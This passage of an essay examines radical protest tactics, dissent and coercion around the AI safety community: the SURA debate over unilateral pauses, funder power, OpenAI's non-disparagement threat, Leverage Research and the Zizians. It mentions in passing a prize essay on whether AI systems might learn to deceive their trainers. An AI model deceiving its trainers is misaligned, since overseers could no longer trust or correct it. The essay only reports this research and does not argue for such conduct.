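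Roger Hallam, one of the founders, carried on with a few others under a new name, Heathrow Pause. In September they set out to fly toy drones at about head height inside the airport's restricted zone, expecting the airport to close under its safety rules. It stayed open, and police arrested Hallam and several others. In 2024 a court gave him a suspended prison sentence.

Extinction Rebellion had kept its name off the drone flights but could not prevent them. A month later, it could not even keep its name off a protest in east London, where activists climbed onto trains during the morning rush hour and angry commuters dragged one of them off a roof. In an internal poll, 72% of respondents had reportedly opposed action on the Underground however it was done. The local group was free to ignore the result because other members could object or refuse to help, but no one had clear authority to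 order it to stop.

### Does nonviolence need a cohesive organisation?

The political scientist Wendy Pearlman (2012) argues in *Violence, Nonviolence and the Palestinian National Movement* that a large nonviolent campaign needs many people to act together and to hold back when attacked, which is possible only if the movement is fairly united. In a divided movement, factions may use violence to compete with one another, and no leader has enough authority to stop them.

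Pearlman's measure of unity has three parts: leaders whom the movement accepts as legitimate, institutions for making decisions together, and public agreement on goals. In her account, a united movement can choose either violent or nonviolent protest. She told Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, that there are several paths to violence but one prevailing path to nonviolent protest.

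Pearlman's main evidence covers 90 years of Palestinian history. In April 1936 local committees called a general strike against British support for a Jewish national home. The leading families, who were often rivals, formed a joint committee to support it, and the strike lasted six months. Armed bands also carried out attacks, but she regards the scale of the nonviolent effort as unprecedented. The revolt resumed in 1937, after the families had fallen out and the British had arrested or deported many of the organisers, and this second phase was almost entirely violent.

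This example also shows why the effects of repression and structure are hard to separate. The British arrests helped destroy the movement's unity, so both explanations predict what happened next. Pearlman accepts that repression matters a great deal, but argues that a movement's internal organisation affects how it responds to repression.

The following table applies Pearlman's three tests to the protest groups described above. The entries are rough judgements, and Pearlman did not study these groups.

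| Group | Accepted leaders | Shared institutions | Agreed goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUWSS | Yes, elected | Yes | Yes | Lawful campaigning |
| WSPU after 1907 | Yes, unelected | Orders from the leaders | Yes | Arson and bombs |
| Clamshell Alliance, 1977 | Mostly, though informal | Yes, by consensus | Yes | Large nonviolent occupation |
| Clamshell Alliance, 1978–79 | No | Breaking down | Yes | A split, then fence-cutting |
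| Earth Liberation Front | None | None | Broadly | Arson |
| Extinction Rebellion, 2019 | Partly | Weak | Yes | Mostly nonviolent, with some actions that most members opposed |

The ELF and the Clamshell split fit the theory well. Extinction Rebellion is harder to explain, because it organised thousands of people peacefully with rather weak institutions. Its written principles and training may have partly filled the role that Pearlman assigns to leaders.

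The WSPU's history is consistent with her claim that unity is necessary for sustained nonviolence, but it also shows that unity is not enough. The organisation became more cohesive and more violent each time the Pankhursts removed their critics. For a group like this, the important questions are what its leaders want and whether anyone can overrule them.

It is also unclear what to count as the movement. Pearlman's theory concerns whole movements, and the British suffrage movement was divided among rival organisations for most of this period. Yet the NUWSS ran a large nonviolent campaign for years. Perhaps nonviolence requires cohesion only within an organisation, not across the whole movement. AI safety has no central leadership, so that would be reassuring about its groups with good internal control, but not about people who belong to no group.

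A group's structure can't explain why some of its members want to escalate and others don't. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* describes a survey that followed 1,427 Australian supporters of climate action over 12 months. The strongest predictor of intending to use radical tactics was feeling that one's own side had suffered more than its opponents. Political ideology made no difference, and people with radical intentions believed in climate change slightly less than others did. If the same is true of AI safety movements, leaders would be mistaken to look for potential radicals among the members most convinced that AI will cause extinction. However, the survey measured intentions, and many people who say they would break the law never do.

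### Do extreme tactics pay?

People who want to escalate usually believe that it will work. Researchers have tested this mostly by measuring public opinion, although winning public support is only one of the ways a protest can succeed. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on causes that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property than to those that used milder methods. The dilemma is that the tactics most likely to attract attention are also likely to reduce support.

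A movement usually contains several groups, and one group's behaviour may change how people see the others. A radical flank, the part of a movement that uses more extreme tactics than the rest, might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or it might make the whole movement look dangerous.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these possibilities in two online experiments with American participants. In the first, 1,116 people read about an animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The group's demands were described as either moderate or radical, independently of its tactics. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.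 The second experiment used the same design with 1,656 people and climate groups. In this one, the group with radical tactics damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

| Average support for the moderate group | After reading about peaceful tactics | After reading about radical tactics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 | +0.24 |
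| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.31 | 73.15 | +3.84 |

Both differences are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly only about 54% of the time. Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a loss about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

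Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. In real life, news about the groups may come weeks apart, and opponents may insist that the two groups are the same people.

Studies of real protests have found something similar, but less consistently. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposed new oil and gas licences, disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. In Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics: helpful or harmful?*, they link greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to more support for moderate climate groups. They also found that protests at the Grand National horse race worsened public attitudes towards animals at first, but attitudes had improved six months later.

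*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes in German news media* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) followed two German groups over a longer period: Fridays for Future, which mainly held authorised demonstrations, and Last Generation, which blocked roads. Mayrhofer and colleagues used a language model to rate attitudes towards Fridays for Future in 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and checked samples of its ratings against those of human coders.

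In the comments, for every ten extra articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. The benefit on the left did not last. Over the long run, 100 articles about Last Generation raised the odds by 7%, compared with 14% for 100 articles about Fridays for Future. People who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, and other events could have affected the results. Still, the study gives moderates little reason to rely on a radical flank for lasting support.

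Protesters may also raise concern about a problem while losing support for their solution. In two Australian surveys by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, people read about either moderate or extreme climate protests. Climatebase's *The climate activist's dilemma* reports that the extreme tactics reduced support for the protesters but increased concern about climate change and willingness to act on it. Clara Vandeweerdt found a small backlash against specific demands (University of Copenhagen, 2025). People who saw activists block a road to oppose new Danish motorways became more likely to support the motorways, even though coverage of disruptive protests generally made people rank climate change as more important.

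Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) examined three years of Just Stop Oil's protests in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*. They found that the group got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In their survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In a larger survey, 16% of the public viewed it favourably. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Support for banning new licences fell in the summer of 2023 but had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security caused the fall, rather than the protests, since so few people knew what the protesters wanted.

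These studies provide little evidence about bombs or arson, because the protests were mostly nonviolent or hypothetical. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined real violence during the American civil rights era. He used rainfall to separate the effects of protests from those of local politics, since rain keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, while places near nonviolent protests became more Democratic. The range is wide, but even the lower figure could matter in a close election.

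Escalation can also give a government a reason to punish everyone who protests. British ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they defended tougher protest laws, although they had begun work on such laws before the group existed. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five of its activists, including Hallam, to between four and five years in prison. Berglund and colleagues found that only 29% of people supported prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general, but in a later poll a majority approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil members.

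## Is dissent punished in the AI safety community?

The Pankhursts drove out many of their critics before the WSPU's arson became a sustained campaign, so a movement's treatment of dissenters may give early warning of worse behaviour. People in and around AI safety have complained for years that critics suffer for speaking up. Their complaints cover three different things:

- disagreement, in which other people argue back, sometimes rudely;
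- social cost, such as lost friends, invitations or standing, which can follow without anybody deciding to punish the critic;
- sanction, in which someone with power over a job, a grant or a membership uses it against the critic because of what she said.

Anyone who publishes a criticism should expect disagreement. Penalising dissent is usually coercive, at least when the critic cannot easily replace what she loses. Social consequences are harder to judge because they can keep people quiet, but nobody has a duty to stay friends with a person whose opinions they dislike.

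### "Democratising Risk"

The best-known complaint came from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk*, a December 2021 paper about their own field, they argued that research on existential risk relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines a hope of transforming humanity through technology with a moral theory that gives enormous weight to future lives. Few people hold these views, so Cremer and Kemp thought it wrong for a small group who do to decide which risks everyone should run.

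In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish the paper. Some readers of the draft improved it with careful criticism. Others accused the pair of bad intentions, and a few tried to stop publication. According to Cremer, these few were often senior scholars who feared that the paper would offend donors and that she, Kemp and their institutes would then lose funding. She did not know whether the fear was justified.

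Two prominent grantmakers replied in the comments on the post. Nick Beckstead wrote that he would not hold such criticism against anyone who applied to him for funding. Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, at the time, said he was glad the paper had come out, and that whoever had predicted that funders would be angry did not speak for his organisation.

Cremer's account is therefore evidence of social harm and pressure from colleagues, but not of a sanction. It rests on her word, and she did not name the people involved. Philosophers distinguish a threat, in which speakers say what they will do, from a warning, in which they say what someone else may do. The senior scholars gave a warning. If Karnofsky was sincere, no funder had threatened anyone, and the scholars were protecting a donor from criticism that the donor was willing to hear.

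This is only partly reassuring, because a researcher who believes the warning will keep quiet whether or not it is true, and the funder will never learn that she had something to say. Cremer and Kemp both kept writing after their paper came out. Kemp went on publishing about catastrophic risks, and Cremer criticised effective altruism again in Vox in 2023. But Karnofsky could correct the mistake only because they had published against the scholars' advice, and a researcher who followed that advice would have left no paper to discuss.

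### Critics who would not give their names

In January 2023, a group calling itself ConcernedEAs posted a long essay called *Doing EA Better*. Two months earlier, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had wiped out one of effective altruism's largest sources of money. The group thought that effective altruism depended too much on a few rich donors, made important decisions in private, and drew its members from too narrow a range of backgrounds. It proposed dozens of reforms, including ways to give ordinary members some say over grants.

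The essay distinguishes between shallow and deep criticism. Members welcome shallow criticism, such as pointing out a mistake in an estimate of how many lives a charity saves. The group thought members were much less welcoming to deep criticism, which questions the movement's basic assumptions or the people who hold power in it. The group said many members privately agreed with them but feared that saying so publicly would hurt their careers and funding. They said they withheld their own names for the same reason.

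The group's anonymity shows that several people were afraid, or at least said they were, but it also makes their fear impossible to check. Nobody can find out whether a funder later turned one of them down, or whether they had seen this happen to someone else. The forum's readers voted the essay up and discussed it at length. A member might conclude that the fear was exaggerated, or equally that the group got a friendly reception because nobody knew whom to blame.

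### Who pays

The fear that dissent will be punished is plausible because so much of the money comes from one source. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, recommends most of Good Ventures' grants. Todd's figure excludes safety research funded by governments and AI companies.

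Good Ventures' half share of funding affects some people much more than others. An engineer who can work for a company or a government institute has several possible employers. Someone who writes about the AI safety movement's strategy, or runs a forum for it, has hardly any possible employers or funders outside philanthropy. On Anderson's account, coercion depends on whether the powerful party can shut a person out of something crucial. Good Ventures therefore has more power over the writer than over the engineer, and the writer is also more likely to criticise it.

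In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work. According to Todd, these included right-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could have feelings, and rationalist community institutions, including LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, had often criticised Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz explained that grants could take up his attention and harm his reputation as well as cost him money, and that he did not want to accept those burdens in every area.

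Habryka's organisation lost a funder, but it is much less clear that his dissent was the cause, since the decision covered whole fields and many of the groups affected had criticised nobody. The organisation appealed to its readers for donations and survived. This suggests that a well-known organisation can withstand the loss of the largest donor, though an unknown researcher could not count on the same support.

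The sources of money may be changing. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees own valuable shares. If they became major donors to AI safety, researchers would depend less on Moskovitz and more on people with a stake in Anthropic, which could make it harder to criticise the company.

### The founders of Mechanize

Another kind of dissenter leaves AI safety to work on advancing AI. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI and had received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. They founded Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do jobs. Its stated aim was to automate all work.

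Many people in AI safety were angry, partly because Epoch had presented its research as a service to everybody who needed to understand AI. Habryka wrote that the news seemed to confirm that Epoch's work had been contributing to the development of more powerful systems. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety charity Future of Life Institute, praised the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most labour would be a huge loss for most people.

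This was disagreement, though it did some social harm to the founders and probably to the colleagues they left behind at Epoch. No public record shows that anyone in AI safety took a job or a grant away from the founders. Doing so would have been difficult, because their backers included rich technology investors with no connection to the movement. Refusing them further grants would not have punished them for an opinion either, since a charity that wants AI to progress more slowly has no reason to pay people to speed it up.

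The case also shows how the movement can lose internal critics. Erdil and Barnett argued for years on the movement's own forums that its leading writers were wrong about how AI would develop. After they founded Mechanize, readers could dismiss the same arguments as a sales pitch. Hirschman's railway had a similar problem, because the customers who knew most about its faults had stopped using it.

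### Resignations and the SURA dispute

In 2026 the pressure on individuals was mostly about whether to work at a frontier AI company at all. Staff had been leaving with public warnings since the winter. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter saying "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising.

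Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached far more people. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote in a resignation note that neither company was acting responsibly. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the note. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, reported that it had 140 million views and more than 700,000 likes within a day or so, and praised Coxon for giving up the chance to get rich. After that, people who shared Coxon's fears but stayed in their jobs faced pressure to explain why.

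That autumn Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is among the most widely read in the rationalist community, published *Against SURA*. He had coined the abbreviation, which stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It covers three demands:

- a company that takes the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI, even if it expects its competitors to carry on;
- its employees should resign, whether they work on safety or on making models more powerful, and even if they think their company better than the others;
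- a country that takes the danger seriously should ban or tightly restrict the work, even if other countries do not.

Alexander thought a worldwide pause was the best outcome but expected it to fail. In March he had used *Open Thread 424* to advertise a protest outside AI companies, calling its demand for a mutual pause reasonable though very unlikely to succeed. In *Against SURA* he called a worldwide pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. If Plan A failed, he wrote, human survival would depend on whether the companies with the most powerful models employed people who cared about safety, and SURA would remove those people. He had made a related argument in 2022, warning that a campaign of shame would do the most damage to the companies most capable of feeling it.

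A worked example shows why the two sides find each other so alarming. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause, which would give people a 95% chance of surviving. Suppose also that pressure on staff to resign raises the chance of a pause to 15%, because resignations make news, but cuts the chance of surviving without a pause by a tenth, because the companies lose careful people. The first row starts from a 75% chance of survival without a pause, which is close to Alexander's overall estimate. The other numbers are invented.

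| Chance of surviving without a pause | Overall chance with no pressure to resign | Overall chance with pressure to resign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77.0% | 71.6% | −5.4 points |
| 10% | 18.5% | 21.9% | +3.4 points |

Someone who thinks the companies will probably make AI safe should regard the pressure as a disaster, while someone who agrees about everything else but thinks the companies will almost certainly fail to do so should welcome it. Each could also conclude that the other's essays are putting everyone on Earth in greater danger, so both sides of a quarrel within the movement can use the argument from stakes.

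Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He complained that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause and had admitted this deep in his own essay. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped training more powerful models and defines the pause to suit its own teams. It moves staff to safety research and existing products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else stops, it starts training again.

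Irving also disputed Alexander's view that a promise to pause if others do is easier to get than a pause. To keep such a promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and he thought companies seldom act on such evidence. His plan is much less demanding for individual employees than SURA, since nobody has to resign.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a harder line. He wrote that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He agreed with Alexander that it is wise to prepare for the failure of a pause, and called this the strongest point in the essay, but he thought many of the other arguments were poor by Alexander's usual standards. He also denied that the community had reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and thought that even a weak version had only minority support.

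Alexander put the chance of success at 90% or more if the companies carried out Plan C really well. Habryka challenged him directly, calling it wild to expect one company with a lead of six to twelve months to solve the problem alone. Alexander explained that he thought the overall risk of catastrophe was 25%, and that a well-run Plan C should reduce it to a little less than half that.

This was a harsh argument, and receiving so many hostile replies at once is unpleasant even if each is fair. A less famous writer might not want to go through it again. But it was disagreement, with at most some social consequences. LessWrong hosted *Against SURA* although Habryka, who runs the site, strongly disagreed with it, and Alexander doesn't need anybody's grant to publish.

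### Telling employees to quit

Employees of AI companies are in a different position from Alexander, because much of the pressure on them is about their characters. Some of it appeals to their consciences. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a LessWrong post, told readers at companies including Anthropic, Google and Meta that if they stayed, they would die full of sorrow and their consciences would not forgive them. This is melodramatic, but the post did not propose doing anything to people who ignored it.

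One commenter on the same post thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone, but still wanted worried employees to stay in their jobs. He argued that their replacements would probably be almost as good at the work and care much less about the danger, and that those who stayed could together press their bosses for a pause when the time came. Another commenter thought the time had already come and suggested a strike.

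Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, goes further and criticises employees by name. Shapira interviewed her about these attacks in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic, a sellout. She called his colleague Amanda Askell one of the most egocentric people ever, and said nobody could be serious about safety and work there. Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US himself, said she thinks it is more productive to treat people at the companies as the enemy, and that she had persuaded him to some degree.

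Being publicly called a sellout by the head of a campaign group is a social harm. But Elmore cannot back her insults with a penalty, because she does not control anyone's salary, and Anthropic's staff can easily ignore her. Her interview with Shapira also has a segment on what might happen if building superintelligence became a crime, and Shapira links to her essay on the idea under the words "AI Nuremberg trials". Talk of future trials is closer to a threat than an insult is, but it is still a prediction about what a government might do. It would become coercive only if the person making it could influence prosecutors, or seemed able to.

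Elmore has a reason for targeting safety researchers as well as the engineers who make models more powerful. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, greatly helped the leading companies build more powerful systems. If that is right, having a safety team does not excuse a company, but if it is wrong, Elmore is driving away the people most likely to notice a dangerous model in time.

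Employees also face pressure not to support a pause. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that people working on AI safety become reluctant to support one because they mix with colleagues who want their own company to build advanced AI first. This claim is an impression, and its author admits that the categories are too simple. But it is at least as plausible as the claim that activists have frightened everyone into silence, because employees see their colleagues every day and may never meet an activist.

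Companies can also impose financial penalties that protest groups cannot. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the threat after Vox reported it. Anthropic used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but stated in a message reproduced in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that staff had never risked vested shares by criticising it. It said it was removing the terms and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

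OpenAI's rule closely fits Nozick's conditions for coercion. OpenAI credibly told employees that a specific consequence would follow if they spoke, and it did so to keep them from speaking. The rule is a clearer case of a sanction for dissent than anything Cremer, ConcernedEAs or the founders of Mechanize experienced, and it came from a frontier AI company.

The issue persisted two years later. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarised New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had joined knowing that AI was dangerous, but they lost trust in the companies' leaders, who listened earnestly to complaints and then did little. In Hirschman's terms, they resigned because speaking up had failed, and Elmore's insults played little part in their decisions.

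### Large and small coalitions

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, joined the argument on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wrote that Alexander had been one of his heroes since his teens, and said he had only medium confidence in his own view. He objected less to Alexander's forecast than to the attitude behind Plan C. Under that plan, a few companies that consider themselves responsible race ahead, pause together near the end, and release an AI they believe is safe just before less careful rivals catch up.

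Buterin thinks the Bay Area's AI intellectual scene has changed from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition". The terms recall selectorate theory, in which a leader who needs few supporters can ignore everyone else, but he uses them to describe ways of thinking. His argument suggests that a large-coalition thinker looks for rules that would still work if everyone followed them, including his opponents. A small-coalition thinker assumes his own side is good and asks how to put it in a commanding position.

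Much of Buterin's evidence comes from Alexander's own writing. In the 2010s Alexander defended open debate as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence and clever rhetoric work equally well for everybody. Buterin applies the same test to Plan C. He argues that any group can say it is building a dangerous technology first because it is more trustworthy than its rivals, and that all of them would be worse off if every group acted on that belief. He compares Alexander's careful essay with a boastful post by an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that in practice they recommend the same thing.

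The criticism of Plan C is stronger than the claim about a change in the Bay Area. Alexander's earlier and later essays show at most that one influential person has changed his emphasis. He would probably reply that he still prefers a worldwide pause, which needs the largest coalition. The entrepreneur may never have held large-coalition views. To establish a shift across the scene, somebody would have to compare what many of its members believed ten years ago with what they believe now, or show that fewer people make the important decisions.

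If Buterin is right, the group to worry about is a small one with control of a very powerful AI, rather than the campaigners shouting at employees to resign. Such a group could coerce outsiders on a scale no campaigner could approach, though it would have little need to punish dissenters among the public. Elmore made a similar complaint to Shapira, saying that company staff who want to guide everyone into a new era without asking are attempting something like a coup against the rest of the world.

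### Evidence of tolerance

Funders have repeatedly paid for criticism, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to suppress doubts about their central beliefs. In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism awarded $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. A year later Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 to six essays that challenged its own thinking about AI. One winner argued that, judging by financial markets, investors do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another, which won $37,500, gave a less than 1% chance that AI systems would learn by default to deceive their trainers.

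The prizes are good evidence that people can safely doubt the danger of AI, but ConcernedEAs' distinction makes them weaker evidence that people can safely attack the funders. An essay about deceptive AI questions a basic assumption, so it is not shallow, but it does not threaten anybody's position. None of the six winners in 2023 asked whether Moskovitz and his advisers should control so much of the field's money.

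Forum votes support the same conclusion. Irving's reply to Alexander scored 438 on LessWrong, which is very high. A week later the researcher Katja Grace published *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), which scored 398. She wrote that people around her worried far too much about overregulating AI, a pause that might never end, and involving the public. Her view is close to PauseAI's, yet she experienced it as dissent. People in AI safety evidently belong to overlapping circles with different orthodoxies, and someone who disagrees with one circle can often find agreement in another.

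However, Irving and Grace were already well known when they wrote, and LessWrong gives established users more voting power. A high score for a respected member is weak evidence of how the same readers would treat a newcomer.

Relations between protesters and company staff are also closer than Elmore's language suggests. Many of them came to the subject through the same effective altruist and rationalist groups, and Alexander used his blog to advertise both the March protest and a San Francisco office where people work on AI safety. *Open Thread 424* explains that the organisers left Google DeepMind off their route because its head, Demis Hassabis, had informally agreed in principle to a mutual pause. The placards that Transformer saw outside Anthropic attacked computer chips and a lack of candour. One, which read "May your GPUs chip and shatter", did not single out anyone who works there.

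Elmore's own position is further evidence, because she still runs PauseAI US despite having criticised Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky and the movement's largest funder, and having distanced herself from the communities that produced the movement. Shapira invited her back to his programme although she had criticised him too, and argued with her about her habit of psychoanalysing opponents.

### Pressure as accountability

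Many campaigners would reject the complaint about pressure on AI companies because they think the companies are the ones imposing a risk on the public. Some of the people building advanced AI say it could kill everyone. The public hasn't agreed to bear that risk and, until there are adequate laws, has few ways to object except by criticising the companies and their employees. On this view, an engineer who chooses such a job has made a decision that affects other people, and they are entitled to ask her to defend it.

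This is a good argument for criticism, including criticism that employees find painful, but a weaker one for penalties. If AI safety funders agreed never to hire anyone who had worked at Anthropic, they would be using their control of jobs to punish a choice that thoughtful members of the movement disagree about. They would also discourage employees with doubts from resigning, because those employees would be shut out of jobs in the movement. Refusing to employ someone in a particular role because of a conflict of interest is different, and often sensible.

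Employees could also apply the pressure themselves. In the journal Philosophy of AI, Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that worker movements may be the most effective route to human survival. A strike by researchers at a frontier AI company, like the one proposed on LessWrong, would be coercive on a neutral definition, because the strikers would impose a loss on the company until it gave in. Few people would think that makes it wrong, since workers are generally free to withhold their labour and the company has much more money than they do.

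The strikers' treatment of colleagues who kept working would be harder to defend. Some of those colleagues might agree with Alexander that a careful person inside the company is worth more than one outside it. Arguing with them at the door would be persuasion, but threatening to ruin their chances of ever working in AI safety would punish them for dissent. The strikers would be better able to carry out that threat than any outside campaigner, because they would know their colleagues' names, friends and probably next employers.

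## What happened in small closed groups close to the AI safety community?

Leverage Research and the Zizians were two small groups that grew up around the rationalist community. Their members relied on the same few people as colleagues, housemates and friends, so they had fewer people to turn to after a disagreement than a researcher in the wider AI safety community, who can often find allies in another group. Leverage broke up in 2019 after its members turned against one another. Investigators have linked the Zizians to six deaths.

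### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders, a philosopher, founded Leverage in 2011 to find the most effective ways of improving the world. The group mainly studied psychology, and its connection to AI safety was mostly social. It organised early effective altruism conferences, and its members knew people who worried about AI. It began in shared houses in Brooklyn, moved to Oakland, and had several dozen members at its largest.

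Anders had a theory of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and members used it to chart their own minds. They also practised "belief reporting", which meant resolving to tell the truth and then saying what they "really" believed. Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), explains that this could do harm by itself, since someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship over a passing irritation. Some researchers later came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. By the end, rival factions were fighting with occult rituals.

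Leverage's researchers lived together to save money, and mostly dated and socialised within the group. Leverage provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when its psychological sessions caused a crisis. Anyone who quit could therefore lose a job, a home, a therapist and a partner at once, even if nobody had threatened them. Brennan reports that some people who left could barely cope outside the group.

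Research teams also kept their work secret from one another, so teams that were working normally could not see what was going wrong in others. Outsiders knew even less. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post by someone with friends in the group, set out basic facts that people around Leverage knew but nobody had published in one place.

In October 2021 a former employee, Zoe Curzi, published *My Experience with Leverage Research*. She described group sessions of up to six hours in which members tried to remove demons they thought a rival team had planted, and months of terror that other people were invading her mind. She also wrote that Anders asked her at least three times to sign an agreement about sharing information, and told her she was the only person who had not signed. Repeated requests put pressure on a person, but they are coercive only if refusing carries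 a penalty.

Anders answered with a letter of sympathy. Leverage offered to reimburse former staff for therapy and promised to publish information about the research involved. Ten days after Curzi's essay, Anders discussed the group's history with Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches rationalist techniques. The LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* links to a transcript of their discussion.

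Leverage also held its own inquiry into former members' experiences. An internal inquiry can reach people and records that outsiders cannot, but the organisation has an interest in the result, and the people it hurt most may not want to talk to it. Leverage's reorganisation is more informative. According to *About Leverage Research*, after 2019 the organisation introduced set working hours and clear lines of management, separated work from personal life, and communicated more with the public. It made these changes partly to deal with problems that had led to the break-up.

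Former members still disagree about how typical Curzi's experience was. Cathleen, a former head of operations who published under her first name, defended the project in an essay that December. Another former member said that the information rules mainly protected private details and had never stopped them from discussing Leverage with an outside counsellor. How much blame Anders deserves is also unclear. People who had been there told Brennan that no single person was responsible, and that trainers who broke others down in very long sessions were having panic attacks themselves.

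### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for the circle around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman who blogged as Ziz. Most were young computer scientists who seem to have shared radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. Seven were in jail in early 2026 and two more had died, so the group probably had only about ten members. They had lived on boats, and later in vans and trucks on Curtis Lind's land in California.

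LaSota had spent time among rationalists and AI safety researchers in the Bay Area but turned against them. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others, who were wearing masks and robes, at a protest that blocked the way to a CFAR retreat. The protesters accused CFAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of serious misconduct. The group was in open conflict with two of the community's central institutions three years before the first death. No evidence has emerged that any AI safety organisation directed or paid for the group's later actions.

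The deaths began in November 2022, when members allegedly attacked Lind and one member was killed. That New Year's Eve, Rita and Richard Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead at home in Pennsylvania. Lind, the main witness to the November 2022 attack, was killed in January 2025. Three days later, border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member, died in a shootout in Vermont.

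None of the criminal cases had gone to trial as of February 2026, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. The table gives the status of each case, based on later reports.

| Defendant | Main accusation | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Having guns and ammunition while a fugitive | Pleads not guilty; no charge over any killing |
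| Michelle Zajko | Murdering her parents; lying to a gun dealer | Charged with murder in June 2026; denies it |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murdering Maland | Pleads not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murdering Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Two other members | The 2022 attack on Lind | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences in Maryland | State case reportedly suspended |

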